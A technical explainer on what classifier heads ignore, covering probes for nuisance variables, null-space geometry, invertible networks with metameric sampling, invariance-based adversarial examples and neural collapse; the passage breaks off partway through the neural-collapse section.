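# What a classifier's last layer discards, and what probes for nuisance variables reveal about it

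## How a classifier head and a probe read the same features

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as X-rays by disease. The encoder, which is every layer before the last, turns each input into a list of numbers called features. The whole list is the input's representation. For each class, the last layer, called the classifier head, multiplies the features by learned weights and adds up the products to get a raw score, or logit. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Most classifiers also pass the logits through softmax, a function that converts them into probabilities that sum to one.

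The features usually contain information about more than the class. A network that recognises cups may well produce different features for a cup on the left of the picture and a cup on the right. Position is then a nuisance variable, a property of the input that the task's label does not depend on. *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) gives geometric distortion, occlusion and lighting as examples for images. Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task. The make of scanner is a nuisance variable for a network that diagnoses disease, but it is the label for one that sorts images by scanner. A nuisance variable can also correlate with the label in a particular dataset, for example if the hospital with the sickest patients has the newest scanner.

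To find out whether features hold a nuisance variable, researchers train a second, small classifier on them, called a probe. A property is *encoded* if a stated kind of probe can recover it from the features. It is *used* if changing or removing it in the features changes the model's output. A successful probe establishes only that the property is encoded. As Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers train the model and the probe separately, and the model's original task plays no part in scoring the probe.

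### The probing procedure

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, a study of fetal ultrasound from Danish universities and a Copenhagen hospital, makes a convenient example. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) follows the usual recipe:

1. Freeze the encoder. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to tell apart four standard views (head, abdomen, femur, thorax), which it did with 95.8% accuracy. They then fixed the encoder's weights and threw the head away.
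2. Label the features. Each image goes through the frozen encoder, and its features get a new label from the image's metadata, such as the scanner model.
3. Fit the probe. A new head, starting from random weights, learns to predict the scanner from the features. Nothing it learns flows back into the encoder.
4. Test on held-out data. With thousands of features to work from, a probe can memorise its training examples, so only fresh inputs count. Near-copies have to stay on one side of the split. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, kept every noisy version of an image, and every question about it, in the same portion of the data.
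5. Compare the result with a baseline, meaning the score that something much less informative would get.

The scanner probe was right on 76.8% of images, with an AUC of 0.914. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) A probe for the mother's ethnicity, on the same features, shows why the baseline in step 5 matters. Its accuracy was higher, at 85.9%, but its AUC was only 0.588. Presumably one group makes up most of the data, so a probe that nearly always predicts that group will have high accuracy despite having learned almost nothing.

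Belinkov's review also covers probes on networks with random weights and "control tasks" with random labels, which expose a probe that is memorising. Another useful comparison is with an encoder trained on the nuisance variable itself. When the ultrasound team trained an encoder on scanner and other metadata as well as the view, the AUC for scanner rose to 0.997, so the encoder trained on views alone had left the scanner readable, but less readable than it could have been.

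The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They likened probes to thermometers that take measurements throughout a network without disturbing it. They kept the probes linear partly because fitting a linear classifier with the standard loss is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Their own experiments mostly predicted the network's original classes from each layer, but they pointed out that a probe can be trained on any labels, to test for information about any chosen factor at that layer. Belinkov traces the practice to two slightly earlier studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, both from 2015, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

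### What the head reads

The features form a vector h with d entries, and the head's weights form a matrix W with one row for each of the C classes. The scores are Wh plus a bias for each class. The bias is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which features matter, and *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) absorbs it by moving the origin of feature space.

Some changes to h alter the scores and others do not. The row space of W contains every direction that a weighted sum of W's rows can produce. The null space contains every direction v for which Wv = 0. The two are perpendicular and together fill feature space, so any h splits in exactly one way into a part from each. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, write the split with a projector:

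P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

h∥ = Ph and h⊥ = (I − P)h

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that still works when some rows of W are combinations of others. Since WP = W, we have Wh⊥ = 0 and Wh = Wh∥. The head's scores therefore depend only on h∥.

Softmax removes one more direction. It computes the probability of class c by dividing e to the power of that class's score by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. Adding a constant k to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by eᵏ, which cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting the average row of W from every row therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. The C adjusted rows sum to zero, so at most C − 1 of them can be independent, and a two-class head uses a single direction however many features it receives.

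The last block of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, and the ImageNet task it is usually trained on has 1,000 classes, so at most 999 directions can affect the probabilities and at least 1,049 cannot. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk assume that most real architectures have more features than outputs, but there are important exceptions. The image model ViT-B/16 has 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, and Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that its head can in principle read every direction. Counting dimensions shows when a null space must exist, but not what information, if any, it contains.

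The training signal that reaches the features h is Wᵀ multiplied by the error in the scores, and this product always lies in the row space of W. The loss therefore doesn't directly push h⊥, the part of h in the null space, in any direction. h⊥ still changes during training because the same encoder weights produce both parts of h and because W itself changes. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk followed fixed random directions confined to the null space of the final head. In a task that predicts which way each visible surface in a photograph faces, one measure of how closely these directions tracked the model's eventual errors rose over training from 0.009 to 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1. That relationship is weak, and they found little change in image classification, so leftover structure in the null space has to be checked for case by case.

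Trained weights seldom cancel exactly, so a direction can belong to the row space and still barely change the scores. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of transformers, calls the strict null space brittle for this reason. It instead keeps the directions that account for a chosen share of the matrix's total energy (the sum of its squared weights) and treats the rest as effectively unread.

### A worked example with two features

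Let the label y and a nuisance variable n be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the encoder produces two features, y + n and y − n. The head has weights (1, 1) and picks the class by the sign of its score. One score is enough for two classes because only the difference between their logits matters. A probe for n has weights (1, −1).

| y | n | Features | Head's score | Probe's score |
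|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The head returns 2y and the probe returns 2n. Both are always right, and both use the same two feature values. The projector splits the features into h∥ = (y, y) and h⊥ = (n, −n). Flipping n changes only h⊥, which doesn't affect the head's output, so by the definitions above, n is encoded but not used.

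Each feature mixes y and n equally, so neither is "the nuisance feature". Setting the second feature to zero in order to remove n would leave the head with y + n, which is zero half the time. This would ruin the classifier without removing n. The head reads some directions and ignores others, and a direction need not line up with any individual feature.

If the features and both sets of weights stay the same but the data change so that n agrees with y 90% of the time, the head still returns 2y and still gives no weight to h⊥. But anyone who sees the score can guess that n has the same sign and be right 90% of the time. A probe for n that reached 90% on these features would therefore not show that they hold anything about n beyond the label. It would look impressive next to guessing the most common value of n, which gets 50%, but the right baseline is guessing n from y. Here the probe (1,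 −1) gets 100%, and the ten points above that baseline are the evidence that the features hold n separately from y. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes this kind of comparison by giving the probe the baseline as well as the features and measuring the gain.

The example also helps explain the ultrasound study, whose main purpose was to distinguish the information a network encodes from the information it uses. The researchers compared the weights of the scanner probe with those of the original head and found them close to perpendicular, much like (1, 1) and (1, −1). They concluded that the network was not using the scanner to identify the view. As a check, they built a biased dataset in which most images of each view came from a single scanner, and the two sets of weights became more aligned.

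This is decent evidence for a fairly narrow claim. If the weights are perpendicular, shifting the features along the probe's direction cannot change the head's scores. The scores can still be related to the scanner, since in the 90% case the weights are exactly perpendicular and the outputs still agree nine times in ten. Other directions may also carry information about the scanner. And "used" here refers to the features. An encoder might have relied on the scanner at an earlier layer, for instance to correct for its image quality, and the head's weights would not show it.

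### Three meanings of "discarded"

People often say that a classifier discards position, background, or anything else its task does not require, and they use "discards" for three quite different situations.

The encoder may discard the property. If a cup on the left and the same cup on the right produce identical features, no probe can recover the cup's position. It is hard to establish that the property has been lost, because a probe can also fail when it is too simple or has too few examples. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent.

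The property may instead be present in the features but not used by the head, like n in the example. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a network cannot distinguish two inputs that differ only in a null-space component, so adding such a component to a legitimate input leaves the output unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe images altered in this way until they resembled nothing in the training data, while the classifier remained highly confident. They also showed that the part the head does not use can be informative. The angle between an image's features and the row space separated pictures of textures from ordinary ImageNet pictures with an AUC of 0.955, better than the methods that used logits. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) reports that, in networks trained on unbalanced data, rare classes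 often scatter more widely in the null space than common ones. That part of the features therefore varies with how often the network had seen a class, which the logits cannot reveal.

The remaining possibility is that the property reaches the scores but doesn't affect the chosen class. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, a scene of simple shapes and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. They then used linear probes to predict how many *other* objects were in the scene, which no question mentioned. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best internal layer was off by 0.60 objects on average, against 2.00 for the baseline. A probe on only the two leading logits, in effect "yes" and "no", was off by 1.78, only slightly better than the baseline. With several hundred logits, the error fell to 0.84.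 The count could therefore be predicted nearly as well from the output scores as from inside the model, but the information was spread over words that the model was never going to say.

Confidence scores lose information at the same late stage. Many systems reduce the logits to one number, the highest softmax probability, and accept the answer if that number is high enough. Shin and Kim note that, for small changes in the features, a single number changes along only one direction in feature space. On ViT-B/16, the other 767 of 768 directions therefore have no first-order effect on the confidence, even though the head itself may discard nothing. The direction that affects the confidence differs from input to input, so this does not mean that the same 767 directions never matter.

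### Why a probe measures accessibility

It is tempting to say that a probe measures how much information the features contain. Information theory has an exact quantity for this, mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a property n and features h,

I(n; h) = H(n) − H(n | h)

where H(n) is the entropy of n, its uncertainty in bits, and H(n | h) is the uncertainty left once h is known. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. In the worked example the two features together carry the full bit about n, and either feature alone carries half a bit: it settles n when it equals 2 or −2 and gives no clue when it equals 0. The head's score carries zero bits about n when n and y are independent, and about 0.53 bits when they agree 90% of the time.

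Processing cannot add to this quantity. The features are a function of the input x and the scores z are a function of the features, so

I(n; z) ≤ I(n; h) ≤ I(n; x)

By the data processing inequality, the features can't contain more information about the scanner than the image does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the language model BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a distinct representation, so the sentence could in principle be recovered from its representation. If probing is supposed to measure how much information about grammar the representation contains, we then know before running the experiment that it contains exactly as much as the sentence does.

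Probes still find differences between layers. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes throughout a ResNet-50, and the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, although information about the class cannot increase from one layer to the next. The error fell because later layers represent that information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same picture as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in time to escape. Hewitt and colleagues use encryption to make the same point. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because mutual information allows for unlimited computation, including breaking the cipher.

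Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure *usable* information, where the observer may apply only functions from a stated family, such as linear classifiers followed by softmax. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. A small change to the worked example shows how much the two measures can differ. Let the features be y and the product yn, with y and n again independent. Multiplying the two features gives n exactly, so they carry one bit of information about n. But the best linear softmax probe can only assign each value of n a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is zero.

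Researchers disagree about what kind of probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a probe's loss yields a lower bound on mutual information and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that will do, because a complex one may compute the property itself. Its success would then show that the property is computable from the features, but would give little evidence of how the encoder arranged them. The choice should depend on the claim. A powerful probe is the fair test of privacy, since an attacker may use any method. For claims about what a head could read, a linear probe is more suitable because it has the same form as the head. When a linear probe on the last features succeeds, a different head on the same encoder could have predicted that property instead of the class.

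### Probing for the label in what the head leaves unread

The experiments so far predict a nuisance variable from the features. One can also try to predict the *task label* from the part of the features that the head does not use, to test whether the head uses all the available evidence about the class.

In the worked example, the unread part is (n, −n). When n and y are independent, it carries no information about the label, and a classifier trained on it would get 50%. When they agree 90% of the time, the classifier gets 90%, using a variable to which the head gives no weight. The label can also be predictable from the unread part because the encoder has stored it twice. If we add a third feature that repeats y and leave the head's weight on it at zero, the label is fully recoverable from the unread part. A good score at predicting the label from the unread part may therefore reflect either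 a nuisance variable correlated with the label or a spare copy of the task signal. Telling them apart requires data in which the nuisance variable is no longer correlated with the label.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. The network's trained head scored 0.575 when applied directly to an early layer, where it does not normally operate. A new linear probe for the same classes on the same layer scored 0.918. That layer already contained nearly all the class information that the network would ever make linearly available, but in directions perpendicular or even partly opposed to those the head reads, and a later block rotated it to match the head. A poor score from the head would be harder to interpret in the last layer of an ordinary network, because the encoder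 might have lost the missing evidence before any head could read it. Invertible networks rule out that explanation because their input can be reconstructed exactly from the features. In work on these networks, a classifier that predicts the label from the variables the head does not read is called a *nuisance classifier*.

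## An invertible network that separates class scores from everything else

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that keeps every detail of its input until the last step, so that they could examine what that step ignores. They were studying *invariance-based adversarial examples*, in which an image changes enough that a person would name a different class, but the classifier's output stays the same. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a change too small for a person to notice flips the classifier's answer. Formally, two inputs x and x* give the same output at a chosen stage (a hidden layer, the logits or the final decision), but an "oracle", in practice a human judge, gives them different labels.

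### Why an ordinary network hides what it discards

To construct such a pair, one has to know which changes leave the output the same. The null space of the head gives those changes for the features, but it covers only information that reaches the last layer. Earlier layers lose information too. A ReLU, which is very common in image networks, turns every negative number into zero, so two images that differ at that step only in how negative some value is become identical from there on. Subsampling drops some values entirely. These losses accumulate over dozens of layers, and no vector in the network contains the lost information. One can use gradient descent to search for inputs with matching outputs, but there is no formula for them.

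A bijective network pairs every input with exactly one output and every output with exactly one input. Its basic building block splits the numbers at a layer into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b + m(a), where m is any small network. Computing m(a) again and subtracting it undoes the step. Because m doesn't have to be invertible, a stack of these blocks can compute complicated functions and still run backwards to recover the image.

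The *fully invertible RevNet* of Jacobsen and colleagues also drops the usual final weight matrix. For an input of d numbers, the network F produces d outputs, z = F(x). The first C of them, z_s, are the logits, and the classifier picks the largest. The remaining outputs, z_n, play no part in the decision. In effect the head's matrix is an identity block followed by zeros, so its row space is the first C coordinates and its null space is all the others. An image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the network needs at least 784 outputs, of which only ten are scores. (For ImageNet, the network first applies a fixed, invertible frequency transform and takes the scores from the low-frequency components.)

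The paper calls z_n the "nuisance variables", which is a little unfortunate because they are outputs of the network rather than properties of the image, and the main question is whether they contain information about the label.

Invertibility reduced accuracy only slightly by the standards of 2018. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18, 28.7% for a VGG19 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50.

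### Joining one image's scores to another image's z_n

With an invertible network, a matching pair takes one backward pass. Take z_s from image A and z_n from image B, join them, and invert:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B))

The new image has exactly A's logits. Jacobsen and colleagues call this *metameric sampling*, after metamers in vision research, which are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. The mixture would be a fair draw from the data if z_s and z_n were statistically independent. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so the mixture may not resemble a real image, and the researchers describe the method as a heuristic.

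The first test was a toy problem in which the network classifies points in 100 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 10, they lie on. It classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. On a plane through two random data points, the decision boundary looked correct. But on a plane through a point and its metamer, there was a path from the inner sphere to the outer along which the network's classification didn't change. A nuisance classifier trained on z_n was also perfectly accurate, and it didn't fail on that plane. This comparison favors the nuisance classifier, because a metamer changes z_n and holds z_s fixed. An equivalent test of the nuisance classifier would hold z_n fixed and change z_s.

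A blind spot like this is easy to produce. Jacobsen and colleagues also defined a classifier that computes distance from the centre using every coordinate except the last. It was perfectly accurate on sampled points, presumably because a random point seldom has much of its length in any single coordinate. But moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the last coordinate doesn't change the classifier's output.

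On MNIST and ImageNet, z_n determined nearly everything a person would see. A metamer with the scores of one digit and the z_n of another looked like the second digit, but the network classified it as the first. On ImageNet, the picture changed to a different kind of object while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The evidence is a set of example pictures, including a randomly drawn batch with some coloured artefacts, with no measurement of how often people relabel them.

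A thousand scores can't specify a photograph, so a great many images must share any given set of scores. These images include natural-looking pictures of other classes, which the small number of scores doesn't guarantee by itself. Their existence means that z_n alone holds enough information to draw a recognisable object.

To check that invertibility wasn't the cause, Jacobsen and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. They took the logits of one image as a target and adjusted the pixels of another for 3,000 gradient steps, minimising the mean squared difference across all 1,000 logits. The logits came to match approximately while the images still showed different things. This is useful but weaker evidence about invariance, because the same result can also be read as oversensitivity. Suppose the search starts from a photograph of a dog and ends with an image that still looks like a dog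 but has the logits of a goose photograph. The logits are too insensitive if the image is compared with the goose photograph, and too sensitive if it is compared with the original dog photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues note that, without a limit on the size of the change, the same image can be both kinds of adversarial example, depending on the reference point.

### The label is stored twice

Because F loses nothing, z_s and z_n together contain as much information about the label y as the image does. The chain rule of mutual information divides that total in two ways:

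I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

A term such as I(y; z_n | z_s) is the information z_n adds about y once z_s is known. Ordinary cross-entropy training raises only I(y; z_s). Once the scores settle the label, I(y; z_n | z_s) is close to zero. The loss does not directly constrain I(y; z_n), which could be anything from zero to all the information that z_s and z_n together carry about y.

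On MNIST, z_n contained nearly all the information about the class. After ordinary training, the scores gave a test error of 0.39% and a nuisance classifier on z_n gave 0.34%. This difference is too small to support Jacobsen and colleagues' remark that z_n does "even better" than the logits. On a test set of 10,000 images, it amounts to 34 mistakes against 39, and counts of that size vary by about six through chance alone. The nuisance classifier is also a three-layer network with 512 units per layer, while the readout from z_s just picks the largest of ten numbers. The result is good evidence that z_n holds about as much class information as the scores do, but not that it holds more.

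Fano's inequality turns these error rates into bits. If a classifier picks among C equally likely classes and is wrong at rate e, the variables it reads must contain at least

log₂C − h(e) − e·log₂(C − 1)

bits about the label, where h(e) = −e·log₂e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). With ten digits the maximum is 3.32 bits. An error of 0.39% means at least 3.27 bits in the scores, and 0.34% means at least 3.28 bits in z_n. By the chain rule, then, z_n can add at most about 0.05 bits to what the scores already provide.

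So z_n also encodes the label, but this redundant information wouldn't help the head classify ordinary test images. It matters only when z_n and the class scores indicate different labels, as they do in the images that metameric sampling produces.

### A loss that pushes the label out of z_n

Jacobsen and colleagues wanted label information to be in the scores and nowhere else. Their *independence cross-entropy* trains the encoder, with weights θ, together with a nuisance classifier, with weights φ:

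min over θ, max over φ, of E[ −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n) ]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the log of the probability that the nuisance classifier gives to the true class. Updates to φ raise this second term, making the nuisance classifier more accurate, while updates to θ lower it by changing z_n so that the nuisance classifier fails.

The justification is the lower bound on mutual information that any probe's loss provides:

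I(y; z_n) ≥ H(y) + E[ log q_φ(y | z_n) ]

The two sides are equal when q_φ gives the true probability of each label given z_n. Training φ tightens the bound, and training θ lowers it. A lower bound can be small while the quantity itself is large, so if the nuisance classifier is too simple or lags behind the encoder, the loss can be low even though z_n still contains information about the label. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest checking for it afterwards with metamers or a stronger nuisance classifier.

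They also add a term that pushes z_n towards a set of independent Gaussian variables, which encourages z_n to be independent of the scores. If the scores fully determine the label, anything independent of the scores can't carry information about the label.

### What Theorem 6 guarantees

The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 6, concerns a shift from the training distribution D to an altered distribution Adv. It has three assumptions:

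1. Training has succeeded completely, so I_D(y; z_n) = 0.
2. The shift doesn't make z_n more informative about the label: I_Adv(y; z_n) ≤ I_D(y; z_n).
3. Under the shift, knowing z_n doesn't make the scores more informative: I_Adv(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I_Adv(y; z_s).

The third assumption rules out synergy, like that between y and yn in the earlier example.

The proof is short. The first two assumptions give I_Adv(y; z_n) = 0. The chain rule then gives I_Adv(y; x) = I_Adv(y; z_s | z_n), which by the third assumption is at most I_Adv(y; z_s). By the data processing inequality the scores can't contain more about the label than the image does, so the two are equal:

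I_Adv(y; z_s) = I_Adv(y; x)

The proof shows that the scores keep all the label information that remains after the shift. The theorem as printed instead has I_D(y; x), the label information in the *original* images, on the right-hand side, which the proof doesn't establish. If the shift blurs every image, the scores can't hold more label information than the blurred images do.

Even this concerns information rather than accuracy. If a shift made the network always swap the scores for 3 and 8, the scores would contain just as much information about the label, but the classifier would get every 3 and 8 wrong.

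### How much of the label was left in z_n

After training with the new loss on MNIST, the error from the scores was essentially unchanged at 0.38%, while the error of a nuisance classifier rose from 0.34% to 27.70%. When Jacobsen and colleagues held the scores fixed and gradually moved z_n from one image's values to another's, the resulting metamers now varied in style but showed the same digit.

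They conclude that they removed "most of the information" about the label from z_n, which is hard to reconcile with Fano's inequality. The nuisance classifier had an error of 27.70%, far better than guessing among ten classes. This means that z_n still held at least 1.59 of the 3.32 bits, so the new loss removed at most slightly over half. The classifier did worse on the training images, but even its 40.21% error there implies more than one bit. These bit counts are minimums, since a stronger classifier might have found more.

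The first assumption of Theorem 6 is therefore false for the network they trained. The argument still gives something if z_n holds some label information, because the same steps yield

I_Adv(y; z_s) ≥ I_Adv(y; x) − I_Adv(y; z_n)

But z_n still holds at least 1.59 bits of information about the label, and a shift might leave all of them there. The most the theory can guarantee is therefore about 1.7 bits in the scores, roughly half the information needed to identify the label.

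The metamers may have kept their identity, even though z_n still predicted the digit so well, because z_n kept aspects of style that go with certain digits, such as the amount of ink or the width of the figure. A classifier could guess the digit fairly often from these aspects even if they don't determine which digit the inverted image shows. The published results don't settle whether this explanation is right, but they do show that metamers and a nuisance classifier measure different things, since a model can pass the first test and fail the second.

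### shiftMNIST

To test the loss under a real shift, Jacobsen and colleagues made two versions of MNIST with a second, easier clue to the label. In one, the position of a single pixel at the left edge reveals the class. In the other, each digit class has its own type of background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel from the first version and paired textures with digits at random in the second.

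During training, a network can satisfy the ordinary loss by putting the clue in its scores and leaving the shape of the digit in z_n. Under the new loss that arrangement is costly, because a nuisance classifier could read the digit from its shape. The test errors after the shift were as follows, where guessing would give about 90%:

| Network | Training loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
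| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Fully invertible RevNet | Cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible RevNet | Independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper's headline improvements, about 38 points for the pixel version and 28 for textures, compare the last row with the first. (The paper prints 38.33 for the pixel version, but the two entries differ by 39.07.) Those rows differ in both architecture and loss. With the architecture held fixed, the new loss lowered the error by 22.4 points for the pixel version and 13.7 for textures. For textures, switching from a ResNet to the invertible network under the ordinary loss accounts for slightly more than half of the headline improvement.

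A 22-point improvement from changing only the loss is still substantial, although the table doesn't report the spread across training runs. But it is far from solving the problem. The same kind of network has an error under 0.4% on ordinary MNIST, and here it misclassified more than a third of the digits because one pixel was missing.

### Putting a limit on the change

The 2018 definition allows x* to differ from x by any amount. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, pointed out that this makes the attack trivial if only the final decision has to match. Given a picture of an 8, any other digit that the network mistakes for an 8 would qualify. The metamers are harder to dismiss because all their logits match. The 2020 definition requires x* to lie within a fixed distance of x and to be an image that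 a person can still assign to a class.

With that limit, the idea became a criticism of robustness training, which teaches a network to ignore all pixel changes below a certain size. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) explains that a linear classifier's sensitivity depends on the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the most that the matrix stretches any direction. Harmful invariance depends on the smallest singular value and the null space, so reducing sensitivity needn't reduce harmful invariance. Because distance in pixels is a poor guide to meaning, training a network to ignore every small change can teach it to ignore some that matter.

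Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to classify 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). They used an automated method to alter 100 digits within that limit. The model gave the original label for 96 of them, but it agreed with human judges on only 63%, because people now saw a different digit in many of the images. The guarantee was valid, but it preserved the original label even when that label had become wrong. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, agreement was 12%.

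Automated labels are a weak spot in this line of work. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that the labels from an earlier algorithm for generating adversarial examples were incorrect, and used human labels instead. It reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of attack when training includes both at once rather than one after the other.

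### The same blind spots in ordinary image networks

Later methods improve on the approximate attack on a ResNet. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) start from one photograph and move towards another, at each step removing the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence to first order. A small correction then restores any confidence lost to curvature. A ResNet-50 kept assigning a high probability to "goose" all the way to an image that people would call a Scottish terrier. Its confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the two images. They found such paths for vision transformers too. The condition is looser than in metameric sampling, since only one class probability has to stay high and the other 999 can vary.

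Optimising an image to match a network's activations doesn't usually produce a convincing picture of something else. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Feather and colleagues found in 2023 that such images, called metamers, looked like noise when they were matched to deep layers of image networks, and that people classified them at close to chance. The fully invertible RevNet's images presumably look natural because their z_n comes from a real photograph.

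Some of these invariances are also peculiar to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers optimised on several models at once are easier for people to recognise. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed photographs by up to 80 of 255 brightness levels while trying to preserve Inception v3's classification. Depending on the method, Inception v3 still gave the original class for about 65% to 91% of the images, while three other networks did so for under 5%. The images don't meet the 2020 definition because people can hardly classify them, but they suggest that much of a network's invariance is peculiar to that network rather than something the task allows in every network.

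### Invariance training with a provable answer key

All of these studies need a person to judge whether the true label has changed. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) avoids this by using a problem with a computable answer. Its networks are given a graph with weighted edges and predict which edges belong to the tree that connects all the vertices with the smallest total weight. Attaching a second graph by a single edge provably changes none of the original answers. Attaching it by two edges can change exactly one, and a conventional algorithm confirms when it does.

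Training a graph transformer to ignore single-edge attachments reduced the rate at which it wrongly changed an answer from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training objective, and barely affected accuracy on unaltered graphs. The training succeeded by the usual measures, but it also made the network less responsive to attached material in general. When a two-edge attachment did change the correct answer, the network's response rate fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

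When Dong and Qin changed the answer by altering a cost inside the original graph, the response rate stayed near 99.5%, so that check would not have revealed the problem. The task doesn't force this trade-off, since running the conventionally trained network separately on each independently connected block of the graph removed every observed violation and kept the response to two-edge attachments at 98.1%. The result supports Jacobsen and colleagues' concern that good accuracy can hide a network's failure to react to things that matter. It also shows that a test for lost sensitivity has to use the same kind of change that the training taught the network to ignore.

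### What became of the split

Invertible splits have held up better as a way to show what information was removed than as a cure for shifts. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) train an invertible network to collect a sensitive attribute in one part of z. Their adversarial classifier predicts that attribute, whereas the one in the 2018 loss predicts the task label. They then set that part of z to zero and invert the network. Removing gender from photographs of celebrities also changed the skin tone in some pictures, because the two were correlated in the data, and this would not have been obvious from a list of features.

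In *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025), an invertible network keeps class information in one component, so astronomers can edit that component and see how a galaxy would look in another class. *LeapFactual* (2025) instead uses a separate invertible model outside the classifier. Run in one direction, the model removes class-relevant information from the image, and run in the other, it adds information for a chosen class. The classifier doesn't need a special architecture, but the split between class information and everything else describes what the separate model learned and is exact only for that model.

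Ordinary networks also need not lose information on the way to the last layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different final states. Because the network is a real-analytic function of its weights, two given prompts can share a final state only for a measure-zero set of weight values, which gradient descent has zero probability of reaching. Billions of comparisons on six language models turned up no such collisions. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt by trying vocabulary items one position at a time, but it needs the internal states at every position, not just the last.

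This is a weaker property than the one built into the fully invertible RevNet. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not strictly bijective and are invertible only on restricted inputs. The proof covers a finite set of prompts and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. When images vary continuously, any continuous function from 150,528 pixel values to the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 must give some different images the same features.

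## How much the last layer keeps beyond the class label

Ordinary training can also make the features of images in the same class nearly identical if it continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) called this *neural collapse* in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They found it in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, after training 480 models for 300 or 350 passes through the data. If the collapse were complete, a probe could recover only the class from these features.

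### The four properties of neural collapse

Let μ_c be the average of the training features in class c, and μ_G the average over all classes, assuming that the classes are equally large. Two covariance matrices describe the scatter of features around their own class mean and the scatter of the class means around μ_G:

Σ_W = average over training examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

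Let M be the matrix whose columns are the centred class means, μ_c − μ_G. Papyan and colleagues describe four tendencies as training goes on:

1. Variability collapse. The scatter within each class vanishes: Σ_W → 0.
2. Equal spacing. The centred class means approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1). This is as far apart as C equally spaced directions can be. Two classes end up opposite each other, and three end up 120 degrees apart.
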